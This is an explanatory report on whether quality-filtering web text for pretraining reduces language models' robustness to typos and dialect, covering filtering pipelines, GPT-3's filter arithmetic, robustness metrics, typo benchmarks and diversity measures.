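# Does filtering training data make language models less robust?

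## How web text is filtered and why filtering might make a model less robust

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. In this stage it learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, called the pretraining corpus, from the tokens before it. Most of the corpus comes from the web, but developers discard most of the text they collect. They keep the documents that pass their quality filters, which are rules or classifiers that select documents resembling text the developers assume to be good.

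Filtering of this kind usually raises a model's scores on standard tests, but it may also make the model less robust. People misspell words, drop punctuation and write in dialect, and a model trained on clean, edited prose might handle such input worse than one trained on unfiltered web text. This idea is plausible, though it rests on several assumptions that researchers can test separately.

### From web crawl to corpus

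Most pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts its size at around 250 billion pages, with three to five billion added every month. Much of it is hardly prose. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), a paper on building an 825-gigabyte English corpus, lists the most frequent 13-token sequences in Common Crawl. Rows of dashes ranked first, with 11 million occurrences. Less frequent sequences included broken HTML, forum boilerplate and password prompts.

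Developers usually run the filters that need the least compute first, so that the more demanding ones have less text to process. One of the early filters is language identification, in which a small classifier uses short letter sequences to estimate how likely a page is to be in English (or whichever language the developer wants) and pages that score below a threshold are removed. Thresholds vary widely. C4, an early web corpus, used a threshold of 0.99, while the later corpus Dolma used 0.5 and still lost 61.7% of its web pages.

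The next step applies rules based on counts. The rules used for Gopher, a DeepMind model, remove documents with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words, and documents in which repeated lines make up too much of the text. Another common rule removes documents with fewer than two occurrences of English stop words, which are very frequent words such as "the", "of" and "with". A page without them is probably a menu, a product list or text in another language.

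Deduplication removes copies. Exact copies are easy to find by web address or by a hash, a short code computed from the text, while finding near-copies takes a fuzzier comparison of overlapping fragments. Albalak and colleagues classify language filters, counting rules and quality classifiers as steps that pull the corpus towards some target, and deduplication as a step that spreads it out, because it removes text that the corpus already has plenty of. Removing text therefore doesn't always make a corpus less varied.

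Of the filtering steps, the quality classifier matters most to the argument about robustness. Developers train it to distinguish a reference corpus (Wikipedia, books, well-regarded web pages) from raw Common Crawl, then score every document by how much it resembles the reference. Another method trains a small language model on Wikipedia and favours paragraphs that the model predicts well. Dolma and RefinedWeb (the corpus used to train the Falcon models) use neither method.

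Finally, toxicity filters and blocklists target offensive or explicit material. Some check only the web address. The C4 blocklist removes any page whose text contains even one word from a public list of obscenities. Other developers use a classifier that scores how toxic a passage is.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) measured how much of a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl survives filtering. They ran three filters separately, then a fuller set of rules modelled on RefinedWeb, then the whole pipeline of DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered public corpus.

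| Filter | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| English identification alone | 28.2% |
| Repetition rule alone | 45.3% |
| Stop-word rule alone | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb rules, including the three above | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline: those rules, then deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

The filters overlap heavily. A page in Russian, for example, fails both the English test and the stop-word test. In *FLUX* (2026), language identification removed 81% of the tokens in a 2025 crawl sample, and a stop-word rule removed only another 0.03%. Most of the 97.9% missing in the last row of the table is text in other languages, which an English-only model would not use anyway. But DCLM-Baseline keeps only about 7% of the English text, and the last two steps alone discard five of every six tokens that the rules let through.

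Other pipelines remove a similar share of their text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that 48% of documents remained after language identification and that nearly 90% were removed in all. For *Olmo 3* (2025), rules on web addresses, length, repetition and language cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion, about 15% of the original number.

### The filter behind GPT-3

A quality classifier only produces scores, so filtering also needs a rule for which documents to keep. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, trained a simple classifier with WebText (a collection of linked web pages), Wikipedia and web books as good examples and unfiltered Common Crawl as bad ones. For each Common Crawl document, they drew a random number from a Pareto distribution and kept the document if the number exceeded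 1 minus the document's score. This gave low-scoring documents some chance of being kept, whereas a fixed cut-off of, say, 0.8 would have dropped every document below it.

A Pareto distribution produces mostly small numbers and occasionally a large one. The higher its parameter, alpha, the rarer the large numbers are. A document passes the filter if the number drawn exceeds a threshold, which is lower for documents with higher scores, so a low-scoring document passes only when the number is large.

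To turn this into probabilities one has to know where the draws start. In the textbook version of the distribution they start at 1, in which case every draw would clear the bar and the filter would remove nothing. Brown and colleagues used a function from NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, and that function's draws start at 0. The chance that a draw exceeds some number x is then (1 + x)^(−alpha). Put 1 − score in place of x, and the chance of keeping a document comes to

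(2 − score)^(−alpha).

With alpha at 3, a document with a score of 0.9 has a 1.1^(−3) chance of being kept, or about 75%, and a document with a score of 0.1 has a 1.9^(−3) chance, or about 15%. With alpha at 9, the value that Brown and colleagues chose, the chances fall to about 42% and 0.3%. The higher-scoring document therefore goes from being five times as likely to be kept as the lower-scoring one to well over a hundred times as likely.

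What this does to the make-up of a corpus is easiest to see with an invented pool of pages. Suppose nine pages in ten score 0.1 and the tenth scores 0.9. At alpha 3 the rule keeps about 21% of the pool, and nearly two thirds of what it keeps are still low scorers, simply because there were so many of them to begin with. At alpha 9 it keeps about 4.5%, and low scorers make up only 6% of that. So the random draw protects unusual text quite well at one setting and barely at all at the other. (Albalak and colleagues print GPT-3's alpha as 0.9, evidently a slip. At that value more than half of the documents with a score of 0.1 would survive.)

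Filtering real crawls gives results much like those for the invented one. Gao and colleagues applied the same rule, with their own classifier, to English pages from Common Crawl. The rule kept 58.9% of the text at alpha 1, 23.9% at alpha 3 and 6.0% at alpha 9, and they chose 3 because it gave them the amount of text they needed. Brown and colleagues chose 9 because it made the scores of the surviving documents match those of WebText. They wanted mostly high-scoring documents but also some that didn't resemble the reference corpora. Their whole cleaning process reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%.

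Brown and colleagues also reported that the filter improved quality "as measured by loss on a range of out-of-distribution generative text samples". Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, and out-of-distribution text is text unlike what the model trained on. If strict filtering left a model unable to predict anything but clean prose, we would expect the loss on such samples to rise. The evidence is thin, though, because Brown and colleagues gave the result in one sentence, without figures, and didn't identify the samples. Predicting unfamiliar writing is also a different task from correctly answering a question full of typing errors.

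### The argument, premise by premise

The case against filtering comes down to three premises.

1. Filtering narrows data diversity. After it, the corpus holds fewer kinds of text (topics, genres, dialects, styles), or holds them less evenly.
2. Data diversity makes a model robust. A model that has read more kinds of text keeps more of its accuracy when its input is damaged or unfamiliar.
3. Nothing else makes up the loss.

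If all three hold, filtering makes models less robust. If any fails, the conclusion no longer follows, although it could still be true for another reason.

Filtering doesn't necessarily narrow diversity, even though a quality classifier selects for text that resembles a few reference sources. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) includes samples from the low-quality part of a web corpus, which tend to be templated listings, repetitive boilerplate and fragments of advertising. A developer can delete a billion such pages and lose hardly any variety because they are so similar.

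Many researchers link diverse training data to robustness. Albalak and colleagues write that methods that make a dataset more diverse can improve robustness, and Gao and colleagues built their corpus from 22 sources in the related belief that varied data helps a model generalize. How well experiments support this link for damaged input is a separate question.

One objection to the claim that nothing makes up for the loss is that developers deliberately try to do so. Brown and colleagues added WebText, two collections of books and Wikipedia to their filtered Common Crawl, partly to increase its diversity, and these sources made up about 40% of the training mix. A sceptic can also argue that larger models and later stages of training help make up for the loss.

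People who make this argument can mean two rather different things by it, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

One concern is that filtering removes whole kinds of text, such as legal forms, dialect poetry or program code, and that the model then does badly on them because it never learned them. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) found that models trained on quality-filtered Common Crawl were markedly worse at predicting program code than models trained on text selected for variety, which suggests that the quality filter had removed much of the code. Adding separately collected code to the filtered text partly repaired the damage and gave the best overall performance of the mixtures compared, so developers can reduce the problem if they notice which kind of text is missing.

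In the other version of the argument, filtering removes errors and irregularities that users also produce, such as "definately", "cant", and sentences without capitals or full stops. A model trained on thousands of ordinary sentences containing "definately" can learn that it means the same as "definitely". If the filter removes pages written like that, the model first encounters the misspelling in a user's question.

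The usual repair, adding books and Wikipedia, restores missing topics and genres but few typing errors, because editors have already corrected the text. Gao and colleagues did include sources closer to everyday typing, such as chat logs, comments from the forum Hacker News and emails from the Enron corporation, but these make up under 2% of their corpus. It is also unclear how many such errors filters remove, since much of the rejected text is boilerplate that nobody typed by hand. The missing-genres version of the argument concerns diversity, which can vary independently of errors. For example, a corpus could cover every genre in perfect spelling, or it could consist only of careless posts about football.

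### The case for filtering

The opposing view is that filtering may make a model more robust. A developer can train on only a limited number of tokens, so every token of advertising takes the place of one the model might have learned something from. Filtering therefore yields a more capable model, which may handle all kinds of text better, including misspelled text, since it can work out the intended word from the rest of the sentence.

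There is decent evidence that quality filtering makes models more capable. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) trained models on two large corpora with quality filters at various thresholds and found gains in question answering. The gains were largest for academic and biomedical questions, even though text from those fields scored among the lowest on the paper's quality measures, so a filter can help in areas it seems to disfavour. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), German models trained for several passes, or epochs, on small high-quality subsets consistently beat models trained for one pass on a larger, less filtered mixture. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) also describes quality filtering as usually beneficial, but cites a 2021 experiment by Gao in which very strict filtering made a model worse on a wide range of tasks.

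In experiments by Mohri and colleagues, sufficiently large models that trained for long enough did best with no filter. This result concerns training-noise tolerance, which is how little bad text in the training corpus harms a model's performance. It doesn't show corruption robustness, which is how well a model keeps its accuracy when someone damages its input. Researchers use "robustness" for both, but a model could have either without the other.

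A result in the GPT-3 paper suggests that more capable models may cope better with damaged input. Brown and colleagues showed the model a few solved examples and then asked it to restore damaged words. It restored 66.9% of words with random symbols inserted and 38.6% of words whose letters had been cycled round, but only 0.4% of words spelled backwards. Larger models made better use of the examples. GPT-3 could therefore undo some kinds of damage even though its web text had been very strictly filtered. But there was no otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered text to compare it with, so nobody can tell from these scores whether the filter helped or hurt.

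The two sides may also be measuring robustness differently, either by accuracy on flawed text or by how much accuracy falls compared with clean text. Suppose filtering raises a model's accuracy on clean questions from 70% to 80%, and on misspelled versions of the same questions from 60% to 68%. Users get more correct answers whether or not they make typing errors, but misspellings now lower the model's accuracy by 12 points instead of 10.

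## What robustness to corrupted text means and how it is measured

If a filter raises a model's accuracy on misspelled questions but raises it more on clean ones, whether the model has become less robust depends partly on how robustness is defined. Image recognition researchers faced this question early, and their answers shaped how people now test language models.

### The image benchmark that set the pattern

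In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) digitally corrupted the test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity. The types fall into four groups: noise, such as the grain of a photo taken in poor light; blur; weather, such as snow and fog; and digital faults, such as the traces of JPEG compression. Developers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, so the benchmark measures how well a model handles unfamiliar kinds of damage.

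The scoring counts errors. For fog, say, one adds up a model's error rates at the five levels of severity and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older image classifier:

corruption error = (E1 + E2 + E3 + E4 + E5 for the model) / (E1 + E2 + E3 + E4 + E5 for AlexNet)

Fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so dividing by AlexNet's errors puts the corruption types on a common scale. The average over all 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower scores are better.

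A model that makes few errors on clean pictures has a head start on this measure. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which counts only the errors that the corruption adds. It subtracts the clean error rate from each of the five terms before adding them up:

relative corruption error = (sum of (Es − Eclean) for the model) / (sum of (Es − Eclean) for AlexNet)

The two measures can give opposite results, as an invented example shows. Suppose AlexNet gets 40% of clean pictures wrong, and 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% at the five levels of fog. A newer model gets 20% wrong on clean pictures and 34, 44, 54, 64 and 74% in fog. The fog errors sum to 350 for AlexNet and 270 for the newer model, so the newer model's corruption error is 77%, which is an improvement. But fog added 170 points to the newer model's total and only 150 to AlexNet's, so its relative corruption error is 113%,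 which is worse than AlexNet's.

Real models showed a similar pattern. ResNet-50, a later classifier, had a clean error rate of 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%. Its mCE was 76.7% and its relative mCE was 105.0%, so it made far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted pictures, but corruption raised its error rate slightly more. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that most of the apparent progress in robustness was progress in accuracy. Accuracy didn't explain everything, though, because the classifier DenseNet-121 did a little worse than ResNet-50 on clean pictures but better on both corruption measures (73.4% and 92.8%).

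### Four properties that share a name

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a model's average accuracy on corrupted inputs, with each corruption weighted by how often it occurs in practice. This average does not measure how much of its accuracy on clean input the model keeps, so they also needed the relative measure. Adversarial robustness is instead the model's accuracy under the most harmful changes an attacker could make within some limit. A model can do well on average and still fail in the worst case, since ordinary typists seldom make the most harmful misspelling by accident.

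In a natural distribution shift, a model is given unmodified data from a different source than its training data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) used several such shifts, including ImageNetV2, a new set of test photographs that other researchers collected to reproduce the original test set. The text equivalent would be a model trained mostly on news and encyclopedias answering someone who writes in Singapore English.

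All of these concern the input. Training-noise tolerance concerns the pretraining corpus, and an experiment on it can leave the test questions perfectly clean.

| Property | What changes | Example with text |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption robustness | The input, through damage without hostile intent | Mistyping one word in ten of a question |
| Robustness to natural distribution shift | The input, because it comes from a different source | Asking the question in another dialect |
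| Adversarial robustness | The input, through someone looking for a failure | Trying misspellings until the answer changes |
| Training-noise tolerance | The pretraining corpus | Adding boilerplate to the corpus and asking clean questions |

An experiment on whether filtering makes a model less robust has to vary both the filtering and the corruption in the test questions. The models it compares must differ only in how strictly their training data was filtered.

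Success on one of these properties is also weak evidence of success on another. Taori and colleagues tested 204 image models and compared their robustness to artificial corruptions with their robustness to ImageNetV2, after adjusting for each model's accuracy on ordinary pictures. The correlation was 0.24, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Robustness to adversarial attacks had almost no correlation with robustness to ImageNetV2 (−0.05). Taori and colleagues add that Belinkov and Bisk found a similar result in language, where robustness carried over little between artificial and natural changes to single words.

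*PromptRobust* (2023), a benchmark for language models, shows how much adversarial attacks can differ from everyday typing errors. Its attacks alter the instruction ("decide whether this review is positive or negative") but not the review itself. In ordinary use, errors are often in the text that users type rather than in the instruction, which a developer writes once and can proofread. The benchmark covers 4,788 prompts, 13 datasets, nine models and seven methods of attack. On a single dataset of 872 film reviews, seven attacks on 12 prompts gave 73,248 tests per model.

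The result of these tests is a performance drop rate, whose formula *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) writes out. In words, it is

drop rate = 1 − (score with the attacked prompt / score with the original prompt).

The drop rate is the fall in score under attack divided by the original score, so a fall from 80% to 70% gives a drop rate of 12.5%. A negative rate means that the attack raised the score. Dividing by the original score allows comparisons between models and tasks that start from different levels. But attacks are designed to do harm, so an adversarial drop rate is a poor guide to how much ordinary typos would lower the score.

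### Ways to damage a text

Most artificial typing errors come from four operations on characters. Applied to "weather", insertion might give "weatrher", deletion "weaher", substitution "weathwr" and swapping "waether". The simplest generators choose the letters at random, which produces errors that few people would make, such as a "q" in the middle of "weather".

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a typo generator based on real keyboard layouts for 12 languages. It puts typos in long words more often than short ones, and more often towards the middle or end of a word. When it substitutes a letter, it uses one from a neighbouring key. It swaps two letters only if a touch typist would type them with different hands, because such swaps tend to happen when the hands get out of sync. It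 leaves numbers unchanged, whether they are written as digits or words. English speakers judged an average of 10 out of 15 sentences with MulTypo's typos to be natural, compared with fewer than five out of 15 with random typos. Arabic was the only language in which MulTypo's typos seemed no more natural than random ones.

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They put typos into 10%, 40% or 70% of the words in each test item. With typos in 10% of the words, the smallest instruction-tuned Gemma model scored 9.9% lower than on clean text, and the largest scored 3.7% lower. Size mattered less in the Qwen family, where the middle model's score fell the most, by 8.2%, and the other two models' scores fell by 5.7% each.

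The effect of typos depended heavily on the task and the language. Qwen models judged whether one sentence follows from another almost as well with 10% typos as without, but their accuracy on school maths fell from about 40% on clean questions to about 27% at the highest typo rate. With one word in ten mistyped, Gemma models scored slightly higher than on clean text in English, presumably by chance, but lost 11.9% of their score in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali. Further training to follow instructions raised scores but didn't make the models more robust to typos, and neither did showing them more solved examples.

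The way typos are generated can matter as much as the choice of model. Zhao and colleagues tested one Gemma model on the same maths problems with random typos, typos generated by MulTypo, and real typos from Wikipedia's edit history. With typos in 10% of words, the model solved 46.9% of the problems with random typos, 53.8% with MulTypo typos and 53.3% with real ones. With typos in 70% of words, it solved 12.0%, 38.8% and 16.4%, respectively. A paper that used random typos could therefore report a much larger loss of accuracy than one that used MulTypo.

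They suggest that models cope better with human-like typos because similar ones appeared in their pretraining data. If so, this supports the case against filtering, since a strict filter might remove those typos. The figures only partly fit this explanation. If it were right, real typos should do the least harm, but at the 70% rate they did far more than simulated ones. This may be because the Wikipedia edits also include some that replace a word with one that has a different meaning. MulTypo may also do less harm partly because it leaves numbers unchanged. A reader can usually work out what "appkes" means, but can't recover the original problem if a typo turns 15 into 16.

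Some languages need a different kind of generator. Most people type Japanese in Roman letters, which a program called an input method converts into Japanese characters. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) imitated this process by converting part of a question into Roman letters, introducing a typo, and converting it back. A small typo can replace a whole word this way. For example, typing "sanak" instead of "sanka" (participation) yields two unrelated characters followed by a stray "k".

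Eleven models answered 384 multiple-choice questions. Their average accuracy was 60.9% on clean questions, 56.2% with swapped letters and 54.2% with substituted ones. Three other kinds of error barely changed accuracy. One was choosing the wrong word among several that sound alike, which turned "currently" into "original sin" in a question about game consoles. Accuracy with this error was 60.5%, a drop of fewer than two questions out of 384. The other two were typing an English word with the input method still switched on and using wide instead of narrow letters and digits. These three errors can occur only in certain text, such as an English word, so they may have left many questions nearly unchanged.

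Dialect is a different case, because a person writing in dialect has made no mistake. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) provides rules for 189 grammatical features found in 50 dialects of English, based on a database compiled by linguists. The rules change standard American English, for instance turning "He speaks English" into "He speak English". The program always applies features that are obligatory in a dialect and applies rare ones 30% of the time. Native speakers checked 92 of the rules, and each produced acceptable changes more than 80% of the time.

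The team used these rules to rewrite the questions in a reading comprehension test, then gave them to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models trained on the standard version. BERT's score fell from 77.2 to 61.5 in Singapore English, to 70.8 in Indian English and only to 76.6 in Chicano English, which is grammatically close to standard English. RoBERTa's score fell from 81.8 to 68.8 in Singapore English. Ziems and colleagues report BERT's largest loss as 25.4%, apparently because they divided the drop by the lower score. Dividing by the original score, as *PromptRobust* does, gives 20.3%.

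Speakers of Indian English also corrected the rewritten questions. RoBERTa scored 77.7 on the corrected version and 76.1 on the uncorrected one, so the rules exaggerated the loss, which was 5.7 points instead of 4.1. The two losses are fairly close for an artificial test, and few typo benchmarks have been checked this way.

### How much accuracy recent models lose

One might expect the newest and largest models to shrug off typing errors. They do better than small models in many comparisons, but they still lose accuracy. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, damaged one letter in each of 10% of the words in four tests of reading, common sense and maths. These are the average accuracies:

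| Model | Clean | Neighbouring-key typos | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, standard | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, with extended reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Surprisingly, GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy when it reasoned at length before answering, though the exact size of the difference is uncertain because the samples for that model had only 100 questions. Among the open models, accuracy fell most on maths. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 84.5% to 56.9% when letters were swapped, but only to 84.0% when "um" and "you know" were inserted. Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to typos breaking words into unfamiliar tokens.

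*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller losses. It applies typos, extra spaces, split or merged words, paraphrases and other changes to well-known tests. For each model, it takes the most harmful change to the words and averages the loss over six multiple-choice tests. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points, GPT-5 lost 9.3, and the open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, lost between 7.1 and 9.4. These figures reflect the worst of several changes, so typos alone lower scores less. With only typos, Opus 4.5 lost about 2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

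Paraphrasing the questions did little harm to most models. Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points and the open models lost at most 1.2, but GPT-5 lost 5.7. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that it may have made the questions easier by standardizing their language. They regard GPT-5's scores as a lower bound because they ran it with minimal reasoning. Given the GPT-5.4 result above, more reasoning probably would not have helped.

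The losses were even smaller in French, where *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) reports that heavy keyboard typos lowered the accuracy of six models by 0.9 to 4.0 points. Larger models lost less accuracy, but the probabilities they assigned to their answers did not always remain more reliable than those of smaller models. A model may therefore still choose the right answer while the probability it assigns to that answer becomes less reliable.

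A recent model might lose anything from about one point to more than 25, depending on the test, the language and the generator, so a single figure for "robustness to typos" means little without those details. Not every irregularity matters. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested models on short requests to a voice assistant and found that writing everything in lower case did no measurable harm and removing the punctuation did hardly any. This somewhat weakens the worry that models trained on edited prose will do worse when a capital or full stop is missing, at least for simple requests.

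In *LANTERN* (2026), one of these benchmarks, Microsoft's small model Phi-3.5-mini had the largest drop on one set of damaged questions, 10.6%. The paper suggests that the model's synthetic and filtered training text hadn't exposed it to such noise. That is a reasonable guess, but Phi-3.5-mini also differs from the other models in size, design and the rest of its training. The ranking also changed from test to test, and on a set of reasoning puzzles some small models did slightly better with the noise than without it.

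### Effective robustness and the verdict on a filter

Comparing models by how many points of accuracy they lose can make a weak model look robust, because it has less to lose before it reaches the level of guessing. In the Japanese results, substituting letters lowered the score of Sarashina-0.5B, the weakest of the 11 models, by 2.1 points, from 35.2% to 33.1%. GPT-OSS-20B lost 9.3 points, falling from 70.8% to 61.5%. But each question had four options, so guessing gives 25%, and Sarashina-0.5B started only about 10 points above that. Both models lost about a fifth of their margin over guessing.

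Taori and colleagues offer a more general way to separate robustness from ability. They plotted 78 ordinary image models, with accuracy on the standard test along one axis and accuracy on the shifted test along the other. The points lay close to a line (after they stretched the scale near 0% and 100%). From a model's clean accuracy one can therefore predict its shifted accuracy. Effective robustness is whatever the model achieves beyond that prediction:

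ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_clean(f))

Here f is the model, and β is the line through the baseline models, which predicts accuracy on the shifted test from clean accuracy. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero. The formula works just as well when the shifted test is made of damaged text. Experiments on CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures from the web, use the same measure.

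Take two invented language models. For a clean accuracy of 80% the baseline predicts 70% on misspelled questions, and for 70% it predicts 58%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Accuracy on misspelled questions | 70% | 65% |
| Loss in points | 10 | 5 |
| Loss as a share of clean accuracy | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Baseline prediction | 70% | 58% |
| Effective robustness | 0 | +7 |

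Suppose that A and B differ only in their training text, with A trained on a strictly filtered corpus and B on an unfiltered one. The figures would then show both that filtering raised accuracy on misspelled questions by five points and that it made the model less robust, as measured by losses or effective robustness.

A developer deciding whether to filter should care most about accuracy on misspelled questions, because that is what users experience. The argument against filtering is that varied or messy training text makes a model tolerant of messy input. Effective robustness is the better test of that claim, because it removes the part of the result that comes from general ability.

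However, high effective robustness is not useful by itself. Taori and colleagues found that image models trained to resist attacks scored 6.7 points above the baseline prediction on a test of nearly identical video frames, but their accuracy on that test averaged 8.5 points below that of comparable models without such training. They therefore also report the change in shifted accuracy, which they call relative robustness, and say a useful method should improve both. In the example with A and B, removing the filter would improve one measure and harm the other.

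Effective robustness also depends on a good baseline, which is harder to get for language models. The image models were all trained on the same dataset, and their clean accuracy predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Language models are trained on different corpora, and their clean accuracy can be a poor guide to their accuracy on corrupted text. In the voice-assistant study, Qwen2-7B had the highest clean accuracy of 41 models but lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B. That ratio could be partly luck, because it rests on 500 requests and one random set of typos. Even so, a line fitted to such scattered points would give only rough predictions, and an effective robustness of one or two points would mean nothing. A fair test of a filter would need its own baseline, made by training models of several sizes on the unfiltered corpus.

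Accuracy can also stay the same when individual answers change, for example if typos turn ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. To measure such changes, Romanou and colleagues ask each question in many versions and split the variation in the results into two parts. One part comes from some questions being harder than others, and the other comes from models answering the same question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. For some models, wording accounted for up to half of the variation. A single change to the questions also altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases.

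### What artificial typos leave out

Generators such as MulTypo imitate the errors people make on a physical keyboard. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, people typing on phones make different errors, and autocorrect changes those errors, sometimes into correctly spelled but wrong words. The high typo rates are also unlike ordinary writing, since few people mistype four words in ten, let alone seven.

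Many unusual spellings are deliberate. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) describes people who stretch "wow" for emphasis, disguise a word to get past a moderation tool, or spell in a way that shows where they come from. It also cites a distinction from linguistics between mistakes, which come from tiredness or carelessness, and errors, which come from not knowing the correct form. Benchmarks based on keyboard typos cover mistakes. Someone who isn't a fluent writer of English will make errors in grammar, word choice and spelling together, and may leave out information that the model needs. Even Multi-VALUE reproduces only a dialect's grammar, not its vocabulary.

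The errors that keyboard-based benchmarks leave out may matter most for the question of filtering. People who believe "definately" is correct write it that way every time, whereas typing slips produce thousands of different forms, most of them rare in any corpus. A generator that replaces letters with their keyboard neighbours can't turn "definitely" into "definately", because "i" and "a" are far apart. If filtering makes a model less familiar with such common misspellings, its score on a keyboard-based benchmark might barely change.

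## Which kinds of text filters remove

To test whether filters reduce data diversity, researchers have run them on text whose topic, dialect or origin can be estimated and compared how much of each kind the filters keep. The conclusion depends on how diversity is measured, because a filter can remove nearly half of the documents in one dialect and barely change the diversity score of the whole corpus.

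### Measuring data diversity

Diversity has several components that can change independently. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) use three that Stirling proposed in 2007. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the documents fall into them, and disparity is how much the categories differ. Adding ten poems to a large corpus of news articles increases its variety but hardly its balance. It also increases disparity more than adding magazine articles would, because magazine articles resemble news.

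Ecologists combine variety and balance in a single figure, the effective number of species. The same formula works for topics or dialects. If p_i is the share of documents in category i, then

effective number = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

The sum, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares. Ten dialects with equal shares have an effective number of 10. If one dialect has 91% of the documents and the other nine have 1% each, the effective number is about 1.65.

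The formula uses shares, so it measures diversity independently of corpus size. Deleting a random half of a large corpus leaves the shares almost unchanged, and therefore the effective number too. Deleting duplicates can raise it. Suppose seven out of ten pages are copies of one advertisement and the other three are all different. If each distinct text counts as a category, the effective number is about 2.6. Removing six of the copies leaves four distinct pages and raises the effective number to 4.

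This measure needs categories, and it treats all of them as equally different. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, replace the categories with a table of similarities, in which every pair of documents gets a value from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). They divide the table by the number of documents and compute its eigenvalues, which are roughly the weights of the separate directions in which the documents vary. The eigenvalues add up to 1, as shares do, and go into the same formula:

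Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

A hundred identical documents score 1, and a hundred completely dissimilar ones score 100. Two documents with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a score of about 1.75. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the idea to a family of ecological indices.

The similarities usually come from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. Many researchers average the distances between embeddings. The diversity coefficient in *Beyond Scale* (2023) does this for batches of documents instead of single documents, and by this measure public pretraining corpora are highly diverse. Friedman and Dieng object that average dissimilarity becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. Going from ten to twenty equally large and wholly different groups of text raises it only from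 0.90 to 0.95, but doubles the Vendi Score.

The choice of diversity measure matters. Su and colleagues compared 21 embedding-based measures on series of datasets in which only one component of diversity changed (variety, balance or disparity), and checked whether each score moved in the right direction. The most popular measure, the average distance between pairs, did worse than several others on all three components. Graph entropy did best overall.

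The choice of embedding also matters, especially for the argument about errors. An embedding that captures topics may give "I cant find it" and "I can't find it" nearly the same numbers. A filter could then delete every page with missing apostrophes without lowering the diversity score.

### C4's blocklist and the dialects of English

The best-known audit concerns C4's blocklist of obscene words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) built C4 with and without the blocklist, which reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million. They estimated each document's dialect with a classifier that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and US census data for the places the tweets came from. The classifier estimates the probability that a document is in African American English, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or an "other"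 category, and they assigned each document to its most likely category.

The blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English and 7.2% of the rest. Here is what those rates would do to an invented corpus:

| Dialect | Share before | Removed | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-aligned English | 90% | 6.2% | 91.3% |
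| Other | 6% | 7.2% | 6.0% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 2% | 32% | 1.5% |
| African American English | 2% | 42% | 1.3% |
| **Effective number of dialects** | **1.52** | | **1.45** |

The effective number falls by about 5%, although one group loses 42% of its documents. If the filter had removed every document in African American English and the other removal rates had stayed the same, the effective number would still be 1.36. Small groups contribute little to the effective number, so losing their documents barely changes it. A measure that accounts for similarity might fall even less, because dialects of English share most of their words.

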